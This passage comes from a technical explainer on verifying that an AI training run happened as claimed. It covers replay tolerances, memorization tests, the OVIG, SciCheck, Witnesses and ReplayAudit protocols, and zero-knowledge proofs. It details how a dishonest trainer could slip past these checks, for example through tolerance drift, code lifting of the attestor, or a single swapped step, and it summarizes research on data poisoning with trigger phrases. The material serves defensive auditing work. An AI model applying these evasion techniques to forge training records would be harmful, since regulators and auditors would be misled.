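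If the verifier can repeat the steps exactly, the tolerance can be zero, and the verifier can compare hashes of the checkpoints. But the verifier then needs the same type of GPU and the same software versions as the trainer, which a regulator or an opposing party in a lawsuit may not have.

### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose the verifier of the toy run accepts any result within 0.01 of its own. A trainer could then add 0.01 to w after every step without failing a single check:

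| Step | Result of replay | Recorded w | Difference | True w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.1424 | 1.1524 | 0.01 | 1.128 |
| 4 | 1.09144 | 1.10144 | 0.01 | 1.0768 |

Each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint that already contains the earlier additions, so the verifier never sees their combined effect. The final w is off by almost 0.025, about two and a half times the tolerance. A trainer can deliberately shift w in the same direction every time, which hardware noise would rarely do.

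Experiments in *OVIG* show how much room this leaves in real models. The simulated cheat was a company hired to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. It secretly pushed the model toward wrong answers on chosen examples, as hard as it could without exceeding the tolerance for the distance between checkpoints. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the one the cheat wanted, for different numbers of steps between checkpoints:

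| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (text classifier) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When checkpoints are further apart, more noise from honest training builds up between them, so the tolerance has to be looser. Keeping fewer checkpoints therefore saves storage but leaves more room for cheating. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B and ResNet, the manipulation hardly changed overall accuracy, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed it either.

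### A valid transcript may not be the original one

Even without tolerance, replay can only show that a transcript is valid, meaning that its steps produce the model when computed correctly. The toy log with (2, 2.88) is valid in this sense but is not the original transcript.

A valid transcript may be enough to settle a dispute over a stolen model, because a thief is unlikely to have one if producing it takes as much computation as training. But a regulator who wants to know whether the trainer used forbidden data needs the original transcript.

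Shavit calls this harder task Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The cheat here is the trainer itself, which knows the true transcript and can use it to construct a false one. It may spend more on the forgery than the training cost.

Shavit calls a protocol for this task J-efficient if the check takes at most J units of computing time, and F-hard if no forger can reliably pass with less than F. A good protocol would have a J far below the computing time that training takes and an F far above it. An honest transcript must also pass with high probability, despite hardware noise.

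Shavit leaves finding such a protocol as an open problem. The verifier has one advantage, which is that the trainer must commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it will face. Verifiers could build up a collection of secret tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not reveal all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Secret tests may deter a cautious cheat, but they would be awkward in court, where the other side would want to know how they work.

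### Testing whether the model saw the data

Choi and colleagues worked on a part of the same problem, verifying the training data. They combined replay with two other tools.

The first makes it hard to design false data that fit the existing checkpoints. The trainer must compute the seed for the run from the data themselves:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a short number the trainer may choose so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example gives a different seed, and so different starting parameters and an unrelated order.

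This would catch the forger who swapped in (2, 2.88) to fit the checkpoints. The new dataset has its own seed, so a run that followed it would start from a different point and use the data in a different order. The protection depends on the dataset being large. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, so a forger could try values of r until one produced the desired order. With millions of examples, there are far too many possible orders for this to work.

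The second tool tests whether a checkpoint shows traces of the data that the trainer says it used. Models tend to do slightly better on examples they have just seen than on similar ones they have not. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization for an example d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

The seed determines which examples are held out of training, so the trainer cannot choose them. If the average loss on these examples is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, then M is 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that M is typically highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on an example, and then gradually declines. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint has memorized the data listed just before it. An invented checkpoint usually lacks this pattern. If a trainer has joined the beginning of one run to the end of another,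 the later checkpoints show no memorization of data from before the join.

A related test estimates an upper limit on how much of the listed data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rises for each example between two checkpoints and finds the level that 10% of the held-out examples fall below. If the trainer used all the listed data, far fewer than 10% of the listed examples should fall below that level. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so if 5% of the listed examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about half of them. Because this is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to repeat that part of the training, not evidence of fraud.

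The seed and memorization tests need only the loss on a small sample of examples, which takes much less compute than a training step. With 1% of the data, they use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, so a verifier can apply them to every segment of the run and replay only the suspicious ones.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, which have a public record of their data order. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training, when the updates become small.

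The method misses several kinds of false record. Memorization tests cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one segment, or 5% of text from a different source, the parameters moved by a suspicious amount and replay confirmed the discrepancy. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go unnoticed, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off). Choi and colleagues say it also misses small direct changes to the parameters, and that a trainer might disguise larger ones by misreporting settings such as the learning rate.

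The method also does not currently apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer cannot compute a seed from data that the run has not yet produced.

### OVIG

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck* that later work produced records that pass the original Proof-of-Learning check with less computation than honest training. Two protocols from 2026 still replay steps but change what the verifier compares and when it chooses the steps.

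*OVIG* is for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. Before training begins, the customer publishes the starting model, the data and their order, the seeds and all other settings. The company trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to these states. A committee then repeats the training for a random selection of these intervals. Fixing the data in advance prevents the company from swapping them later, but a developer training its own model would usually choose the data itself and would not have to fix them in advance unless someone required it.

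After repeating an interval, each committee member has its own version of the final state. Using the same batch of data, it computes the gradient at that state and at the one the company recorded, then compares the two gradients entry by entry. Members compare gradients because training software often scales or limits gradients before applying them, which can make a deviation hard to see in the parameters. They compare entry by entry because a single distance for the whole model can hide a large change to a few of its numbers.

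To set the limits, the customer or a contractor first runs some honest training on many types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. The resulting profile of normal differences includes, for example, the level that half of the entries stay below and the level that 90% stay below. The limits are three times the measured levels, and an interval must stay within them at every listed percentage.

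The paper tests this on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, with ten types of GPU. Even before tripling, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the tripled limits, the highest rate was 1.1%, after a change of dataset. The simulated cheats dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, computed with less precision than declared or altered the input data. The committee's check caught every altered interval. Attempts to push models toward chosen wrong answers often passed the distance check but never succeeded under the new limits.

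These results apply to intervals that the committee repeats. In the paper's main overhead example, a company fine-tunes about 25 million parameters of Qwen3-4B for a million steps, saving its state every 2,000 steps. A committee of five repeats 25 of the 500 intervals. This takes 14.3% more computation than unverified training, not counting the one-time work of setting the limits. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of after every step reduces storage by a factor of 1,996, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

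But a company that falsifies just one interval has only a 5% chance of being caught. It would have to falsify about 56 of the 500 intervals for the chance to reach 95%. The protocol compensates for this by requiring a deposit that the company loses if any repeated interval fails. In the example, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit may deter a contractor who cuts corners to save money, but it would hardly deter a state that wants to hide a forbidden training run.

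The protocol also assumes that most committee members are honest, and they see the training data. It does not cover direct attacks on the optimizer state.

### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who want to verify each other's models. Scientists often try many settings before they find ones that work, so SciCheck does not require them to record this exploration. When a scientist has a candidate to submit, she posts its full specification to a public ledger and then trains the model. A second scientist trains a reference model to the same specification, starting from different random numbers.

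The verifying scientist first compares statistics. For every batch, both scientists record figures such as the loss, the size of the gradient and the spread of its entries. A small model trained on the reference run then judges whether the submitted figures look normal. One useful figure measures how consistently the entries of the gradient point in one direction:

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

ḡ is the average of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. If a cheat reverses the sign of a fraction f of the entries, η falls by a factor of about (1 − 2f)². Reversing a tenth of the signs lowers η to 64% of its normal value, and reversing three tenths lowers it to 16%, so weak tampering may leave η within its normal range. A cheat who copies statistics from a genuine run can evade this layer entirely, and none of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish these fabricated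 runs from honest ones.

For that reason, the verifying scientist also repeats some short segments. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer commits to all the checkpoints from that pass with a single Merkle root. The verifier then uses public randomness generated after the commitment to select the segments to check. If a fraction s of the segments are fabricated and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching the cheat is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For example, if a fifth of the segments are fabricated, 14 checks give a chance of about 96%.

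After each pass, the trainer can delete the segments that were not selected, which reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Deleting them this early conflicts with the guarantee, which holds only if the draws stay secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run. If the total number of checks is fixed and the trainer learns the draws after each pass, she may know near the end that few checks remain.

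Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on 2,700 training runs with three small types of neural network. Some runs were honest, and others had reversed gradients, false labels in the data or invented steps. They report F1 scores of 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 for the three types. An F1 score combines the share of false runs that a test catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. SciCheck wrongly rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs. Replay accounted for most of the accuracy.

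Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once more, mainly because of the reference run. This was practical because the networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. For a model that costs millions of dollars to train, a verifier would have to skip the reference run, and would lose the statistical layer and the usual way of setting the tolerance for replay.

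## The Witnesses system: linking each recorded step to the next

Replaying a step tests what happened during that step. It cannot reveal what happened between two steps unless the record also shows that the later one began exactly where the earlier one ended. Suppose the trainer of the toy run finishes step 2 at w = 0.92, then secretly trains on an undeclared example, (1, 5), which moves w to 1.328. Steps 3 and 4 continue from there with their declared batches:

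| Recorded step | w before | Batch | w after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 2) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (2, 4) | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.328 | (1, 3) | 1.4952 |
| 4 | 1.4952 | (2, 2) | 1.29712 |

The arithmetic in every line is correct, so a verifier who replays any of these steps will find nothing wrong. The verifier can detect the fraud only by comparing the end of step 2 with the start of step 3.

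This comparison is trivial for a model with one parameter, but a large model requires far more storage. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two more numbers for each parameter. For a model with 2 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, the full state takes up about 24 gigabytes, and saving it at each of a million steps would take 24 petabytes. The trainer cannot leave out the optimizer state, because a replay needs it.

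Other replay protocols save the training state only occasionally and repeat whole stretches of training. The Witnesses system of Liu and Sharma instead records a short summary of the state before and after every step. (It is unrelated to the witnesses that countersign public logs.) The verifier checks that the summary after each step matches the summary before the next, and the system replays a small random sample of steps.

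This replay runs on the trainer's own machine. A program called the prover runs alongside the training, writes the log and repeats the selected steps. The verifier checks the log without repeating any training. The trainer may control the training script, the data, the memory and the storage, but the system depends on the trainer being unable to manipulate one part of the prover, the attestor.

### One update record

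The log begins with hashes of the starting parameters, the starting optimizer state and the update function, which is the compiled program that carries out a step. The prover also measures the size of this program, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data inside it. For each step, the prover then does the following:

1. Before the step, it records a sketch of the parameters, a hash of the optimizer state and two hashes of the batch. The sketch is a short summary that the prover computes by multiplying the parameters by fixed numbers.
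2. After the step, it records the sketch of the new parameters and the hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from a hash of these entries and the previous record. If the number is at most p, it replays the step. In the experiments, p was 0.01.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared update function on the old state and compares the resulting sketch and the complete optimizer state with those from the training. It also picks one parameter at random and writes both versions of its value to the log.
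5. If the trainer releases a checkpoint, it adds a hash of all the parameters and the values of a few randomly chosen ones.

The prover signs each record together with a hash of the previous record and the public key for the next one. The prover uses each secret key to sign only one record, then derives a new key by hashing, much as in Schneier and Kelsey's secure log.

The trainer learns whether a step will be replayed only after committing to the states before and after it. The attestor mixes a secret into the hash and changes the secret after each use to stop the trainer from repeatedly altering the record until the choice is favorable.

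Replay also needs the old state, which training normally overwrites. The prover copies the optimizer state to the computer's main memory and recovers the old parameters by subtracting the latest change from the new ones. It could also copy the state only every N steps and replay from the last copy when necessary. If a copy costs γ and replaying a step costs ε, the average extra cost per step is

γ/N + ½εp(N − 1)

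If both cost the same and p is 0.01, the cheapest interval is about 14 steps.

The hash of the optimizer state uses secret random numbers that the attestor draws for each boundary between steps. It scrambles every entry with these numbers and adds up the results. If someone swaps the state between two steps, one round of hashing misses the swap with probability at most 1/2, and T rounds all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵀ, which is about one in a trillion for 40 rounds.

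### The sketch of the parameters

Liu and Sharma multiply each parameter matrix by a fixed, public matrix Q. They cannot use secret random numbers here because a verifier who later receives the finished model has to recompute its summary and find it in the log. The columns of Q are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Q has fewer columns than the parameter matrix, so the result is smaller. The prover hashes the results for all the parameter matrices and combines them into a single hash.

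Here is an example with a 3 × 3 parameter matrix θ and a Q with two columns:

```
      3  0  3              1   2             3   0
θ  =  0  3  6     Q  = ⅓ · 2   1      θQ  =  6  −3
      6  3  0              2  −2             4   5
```

Suppose a trainer changes the first row of θ, (3, 0, 3), without declaring it:

| New first row | Entries changed | First row of the sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
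| (3, 0, 3) | 0 | (3, 0) |
| (3, 0, 3.3) | 1 | (3.2, −0.2) |
| (3.2, −0.1, 3) | 2 | (3, 0.1) |
| (3.2, −0.2, 3.1) | 3 | (3, 0) |

The change to two entries cancels out in the first column of the sketch but shows up in the second. With this Q, the only changes to a row that cancel out in both columns are multiples of (2, −2, 1). These affect all three entries, so a change to just one or two entries always shows up in the sketch.

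If Q has ℓ columns drawn at random and then made orthonormal, a change to one row of θ must affect at least ℓ + 1 entries to stay hidden. The more entries a change affects, the more likely the prover is to catch it by replaying the step and comparing one randomly chosen parameter. In the example, the hidden change affects three of the nine parameters, so this comparison would catch it one time in three.

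### Checking whether a text was used

One of the two batch hashes is an ordinary cryptographic hash, which commits the trainer to the whole batch. It is of little use to an author who wants to find a single passage, because the batch contains other text as well. The second is a rolling hash. The prover moves a window of L tokens along the batch and computes a number at each position:

H = x₁aᴸ⁻¹ + x₂aᴸ⁻² + … + x_L (mod m)

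Here x₁ to x_L are the window's tokens written as numbers, a is a fixed base, and m is a large prime. Suppose L is 3, a is 10, and the batch begins with tokens 4, 7, 1 and 8. Before reduction modulo m, the first two windows give 471 and 718. The prover can get the second number from the first by removing the 4, multiplying by 10 and adding 8, so it does not have to reprocess the whole window.

To check whether a passage was in the training data, the verifier computes the passage's rolling hashes and searches the log for them. A match suggests that the recorded batch contained the same L tokens. If there are no matches, no recorded batch contained any stretch of L tokens from the passage. An author can therefore get evidence that a book was absent without seeing the other training data. An ordinary Merkle tree provides such evidence less directly. The drawback is that the log needs a hash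 for nearly every token.

The search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a translation, or a copy with at least one token changed in every stretch of L tokens. A match can also be misleading, because someone who knows a and m can construct a different passage with the same rolling hash. If a match is disputed, the trainer could reveal the batch, which the verifier can check against the cryptographic hash.

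A search of the log also cannot detect training from before the log began. If the run starts from an existing model, that model may already have been trained on the book. Liu and Sharma give the verifier access to the starting state and assume that inspection would reveal any large amount of undeclared information in it. That assumption is reasonable for random starting values that the verifier can regenerate from a seed, but much less so for an existing model, because its parameters do not contain a readable list of its training data.

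Liu and Sharma have built a public leaderboard on top of the system. Trainers send logs to a website during training, and the website checks them as they arrive. It compares the text hashes with a central collection of known datasets and shows which datasets it found and how much of the text it identified. For later searches, it keeps the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can produce false matches but never misses a stored hash. Trainers can also record a model's inputs and outputs on a benchmark, but the leaderboard does not verify the scoring.

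### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and Sharma prove that the verifier accepts honest logs and limit the probability that it accepts false ones. The completeness theorem covers the honest case. If every recorded step follows the declared update function and the log contains the released model, then

Pr[verifier accepts] = 1

The soundness theorem covers a log with at least k false steps. Leaving out the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the limit is

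Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ (1 − pg/n)ᵏ

Here p is the probability that the prover replays a step, n is the number of parameters, and g is the smallest number of parameters a change can affect and still stay hidden from the sketch. In the 3 × 3 example, g is 3 and n is 9. The theorem also shows that if all the steps are correct but the released model does not come from the log, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability.

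The proofs make four main assumptions:

- The hashes, signatures and commitments are secure, and so is the attestor.
- The prover chooses each step for replay independently, and the trainer gets only one attempt per run.
- The attestor ensures that the parameters at the end of one step are the same as those at the start of the next.
- The trainer has limited computing power.

The assumption about the parameters between steps is especially important. If someone changed the parameters between two steps in a way the sketch didn't detect, the two sketches would still match. A replay of the next step wouldn't reveal the change either, because it would start from the altered parameters. Liu and Sharma prove that a swap of the optimizer state is very likely to be noticed, but they rely on the attestor to prevent a swap of the parameters.

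The completeness theorem also does not account for rounding. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to a parameter of 1.00 leaves it at 1.00, so a prover that subtracts 0.004 to recover the old parameter gets 0.996. An honest prover may therefore start its replay from slightly wrong values.

The limit in the soundness theorem can be very weak. If a model has 100 million parameters, a hidden change must affect at least 100 of them, and p = 0.01, then pg/n is one in 100 million. The theorem would then allow a log with a million false steps up to a 99% chance of passing. This worst case assumes that the trainer hides every change from the sketch and alters as few parameters as possible. Undeclared training normally changes many more parameters and shows up in the sketch. Each replay then catches the false step, and the limit becomes the usual (1 − p)ᵏ of random sampling. Experiments would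 have to show whether a determined cheat can do better than this.

Even under the usual limit, when k is small, a dishonest trainer could use a single false step to replace the entire model with one trained elsewhere, then continue honestly. The sketches before and after every other step would match, so the trainer would have a 99% chance of escaping detection. The log can include the model's highest-scoring predictions for each input, which might reveal a sudden jump.

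Liu and Sharma argue that a trainer could not realistically restart the run until the random choices were favorable, because this would take about 100 full runs on average. That figure is right for a log with about 460 false steps. With a single false step, the trainer would usually succeed on the first run.

### Detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the data tests, they substituted, added or removed text without declaring it, spread these changes evenly over the run and replayed 1% of the steps. Detection was nearly certain at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, and detection rates closely matched the theory. Choi and colleagues' memorization tests did not reliably detect added data. A method that copied out the full state for replay was much slower than Witnesses.

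Liu and Sharma refer to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) for what counts as poisoning. In that paper, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

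A 1% sample is more likely to catch such an attack if the documents are spread over more steps. The sampling formula gives a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those steps if there are 250 of them, but only about 10% if there are ten. Packing the documents into fewer steps may weaken the attack, however. In separate tests on an existing model, Souly and colleagues found that heavily poisoned batches required more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on such data to learn the behavior, but leave this to future research. Still, a trainer that controls the whole run can supply as many examples as it likes or change the parameters directly.

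In tests, the sketch detected random changes to the parameters of a 100-million-parameter model almost every time. It sometimes missed changes confined to particular parts of the model, but these had almost no effect on the model's outputs. Liu and Sharma also ran an adversarial test with full knowledge of the sketch and found no way to change the model's behavior meaningfully without detection.

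### Cost and scale

In the main performance tests, Witnesses increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The largest model had 2.02 billion parameters and was split across two NVIDIA H100 GPUs. These GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, so the prover could copy the state with little extra delay. The verifier needs only one processor core to check the log as it arrives, and its memory use stays constant as the log grows.

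The overhead measurements covered 100 million tokens of training. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need about 40 billion tokens, or 400 times as many. The tests also used dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, and did not include reinforcement learning. They do not show how the system would perform on thousands of GPUs, where the parameters are split in more complicated ways.

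Hardware failures could also be a problem, because long runs often have to restart from a checkpoint after a machine breaks down, and the proofs require the verifier to reject any run that the trainer aborts. Without this rule, a dishonest trainer could restart whenever the prover selected a false step. A system for long runs would need a way to distinguish real failures from faked ones.

### A program that the trainer must not copy

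The proofs and the tested software use different attestors. For the proofs, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographically secure method such as a zkVM, which produces a proof that a program ran correctly. For speed, the tested software instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside a program so that even someone who controls the computer cannot extract them. They assume that the trainer cannot copy this program for use elsewhere, modify it without breaking the log, or imitate its behavior. The 19% overhead applies only to the tested software.

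White-box cryptography has a poor record against public attacks. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Amadori et al., 2020) reports that attackers extracted the encryption keys from every program submitted to contests in 2017 and 2019, within days or weeks. Entrants in the WhibOx contest (2024) submitted programs meant to hide a signing key, which is closer to what Witnesses needs. Attackers broke all the entries, and the winning team alone broke 46.

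Experts in the contests repeatedly failed to keep keys hidden in this way. Their entries were not copies of Liu and Sharma's program, so these failures do not show that Witnesses is insecure. But anyone who extracted the attestor's keys could sign a log of training that never took place.

Keeping the keys hidden would not be enough. Alpirez Bock and colleagues explain that an attacker can often copy the entire program, with the key still inside, and use it elsewhere, which is called code lifting. A trainer who copied the attestor this way could test a false step on the copy and use it in the real run only if it would not be replayed. Alpirez Bock and colleagues recommend tying such programs to a particular hardware device, so that a copy would be useless without it.

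The attestor also runs in the same Python environment as the trainer's own code, which could try to alter the functions the attestor calls. The system fingerprints these functions and blocks several ways of changing them, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort. They gave the packaged software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a log, which it failed to do in eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and the agent's failure is weak evidence compared with contests in which teams of specialists had weeks or months.

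### Letting outsiders repeat the steps

The attestor has to be trusted because the trainer's machine does the replay. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), an independent auditor does it instead. The system is for companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company commits to a record of each step and saves checkpoints of the complete state at regular intervals, including the optimizer and random number generator states. Once the record is sealed, the auditor selects steps at random and replays them from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

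The auditor is more likely to check steps with unusual changes in the loss or parameters, but also samples some steps from the whole run. In tests with deliberate errors, the unusual group included 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, this selection cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two settings with false learning rates. When the unusual group included none of the skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random selection. The sample sizes in these comparisons were calculated using the locations of the errors, which a real auditor would not know.

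The auditor needs to see the data and the saved states. Storage is manageable partly because the company uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Saving the full state of a large model during pretraining would take far more space.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets anyone repeat the steps. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Their software produces exactly the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. To achieve this, they had to fix the order of additions and also handle differences in how chips do arithmetic. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice, and some replace extremely small numbers with zero. The software imposes one rule for each such case,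 which makes it somewhat slower.

Because results match exactly, an auditor does not have to allow for small numerical differences or trust a program on the trainer's machine. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people each check a few steps. If together they covered every step, they would catch even a single false one. But every volunteer needs the training data and code, which commercial developers usually keep secret.

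## Zero-knowledge proofs: checking a training run without seeing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, a trainer could convince an outsider that every step of a run is correct without revealing the data or the parameters. The obstacle is that proving a step takes far more computation than carrying it out.

### What the trainer proves

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof of training as showing that the new parameters result from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings. For the toy run, the trainer would publish the update rule and commitments to the four batches, the starting value 0 and the final value 1.0768. It would then prove that it knows numbers that fit these commitments and obey the rule at every step.

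The proof system needs three properties:

- Completeness: an honest trainer can convince the verifier of a true statement.
- Soundness: a trainer with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal test for zero knowledge. A program that knows only the public statement must be able to produce messages that nobody can feasibly distinguish from those of a real proof. If the verifier could have produced such messages itself, it learns nothing about the data from the real ones.

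The public statement can itself reveal trade secrets. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the trainer and the verifier agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rates.

A valid proof is also evidence only that the arithmetic is correct, not that the recorded run is the one that took place. The forger who replaced (1, 3) with (2, 2.88) could produce a valid proof, because the false batch leads to the same parameters. The trainer therefore still has to commit to the data before the run and derive the seed from a random number published later. It can also prove that it followed the rule for deriving the seed.

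Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency world often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only succinct, meaning short. A short proof may still leak private data. So may a zkVM, such as the one Liu and Sharma assume in their security proofs, despite its name. A zkVM proves that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly, so nobody has to translate the program into equations by hand. The training systems below instead use equations written specially for neural networks.

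### One step as an equation

Proof systems work with whole numbers. To remove the decimals from the toy run, we can count each parameter in units of 0.0001, so that w = 0.2 becomes W = 2,000. The update rule is then

10W′ = 10W − (Wx − 10,000y)x

In step 2, W is 2,000 and the batch is (2, 4). The right-hand side is 20,000 − (4,000 − 40,000) × 2 = 92,000, so W′ is 9,200, which stands for 0.92.

Many proof systems allow only one multiplication of secret numbers per equation, so the trainer splits the rule into three parts:

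| Equation | Values in step 2 |
| --- | --- |
| a = W · x | 4,000 = 2,000 · 2 |
| g = (a − 10,000y) · x | −72,000 = −36,000 · 2 |
| 10W′ = 10W − g | 92,000 = 20,000 + 72,000 |

The trainer commits to all these numbers, keeps them secret and proves that the equations hold.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and results wrap around after p − 1. If p is 1,000,003, then −36,000 becomes 964,003. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the numbers in real systems are either 31 to 64 bits or about 256 bits long.

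Rounding takes extra work to prove. If the toy run continued with a fifth step on the batch (1, 3), w would become 1.26912, and W′ would have to be 12,691.2. The trainer rounds this down to 12,691 and writes 10W′ + r = 126,912, with remainder r = 2. It must also prove that r is between 0 and 9. Otherwise it could choose any W′ and let r make up the difference.

### Checking many equations at once

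Take the invented log with the checkpoints 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0768. For each step, subtract the right-hand side of the update rule from the left. An honest log gives 0 every time, but this one gives 10,000, −28,000, 7,000 and 7,680. Once the trainer has committed to the log, the verifier picks a random number c from the field, and the trainer has to prove that

10,000 − 28,000c + 7,000c² + 7,680c³ = 0

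This equation has at most three solutions, so at most three of the 1,000,003 possible values of c would let the false log pass. For a correct log, all four coefficients are 0 and the equation holds for every c. Real systems choose c from so many values that a false log has a negligible chance of passing.

A proof that covers the whole run, unlike the replay of a small sample, would almost certainly expose even a single false step. The trainer can also compute c from a hash of its own commitments, so no verifier has to be present. With replay, a trainer could cheat by retrying until the hash is favorable, but here each attempt has too small a chance of success for that to work.

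Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms. Suppose the trainer claims that four secret products, 1, 2, 3 and 4, add up to 10. The trainer writes them as the values of f(s, t) = 1 + 2s + t, where s and t are each 0 or 1.

1. The trainer adds up the terms for both values of t and sends the result, 3 + 4s. The verifier checks that the values at s = 0 and s = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random s, say 5, for which the formula gives 23.
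2. The trainer sends f(5, t), which is 11 + t. The values at t = 0 and t = 1 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23. The verifier picks a random t, say 7, which gives 18.
3. The trainer uses its commitment to f to prove that f(5, 7) really is 18.

A trainer who claimed a sum of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different lines cross in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at the random s. The trainer then has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the last check exposes it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The messages in this example reveal some information about the products, which zero-knowledge versions hide.

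### Nonlinear functions and the backward pass

Networks also contain functions that do not reduce to a few additions and multiplications. One is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For each input z, Sun and colleagues have the trainer commit to its absolute value m and to a number b, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then describe ReLU:

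- the input is z = m(2b − 1)
- the output is mb
- in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the outgoing gradient is b times the incoming one

For z = −3, m is 3 and b is 0. The equations give −3 for the input, 0 for the output and 0 for the gradient. The trainer must also prove that b is 0 or 1 and that m is not negative.

For functions such as exponentials, the trainer proves that every input-output pair it used is in a public table of permitted pairs. A proof of training has to cover these functions in both the forward and backward passes, as well as the optimizer, while a proof of running the model covers only the forward pass.

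### Where the cost comes from

AI chips are designed for fast arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes many smaller multiplications. Xia and colleagues note that most provers don't use a GPU's fastest units.

The proof must also account for every intermediate value. One LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues found that a LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model with texts of 2,048 tokens needed 45 gigabytes, too much for a 40-gigabyte GPU. On an 80-gigabyte GPU, the proof took 327 seconds.

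Part of the proving time does not depend on the amount of text in a step. In the tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, proving that the computation used the committed weights took about 11.5 seconds, whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. The corresponding work for intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. A trainer could therefore reduce the proving time per token by taking fewer, larger steps.

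LoRA is an easy case because the original weights never change, so the trainer commits to them once. That commitment took 156 to 554 seconds in the tests on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In ordinary training, every parameter changes at every step, so the trainer would have to account for a full set of new values each time.

### Joining the steps into one certificate

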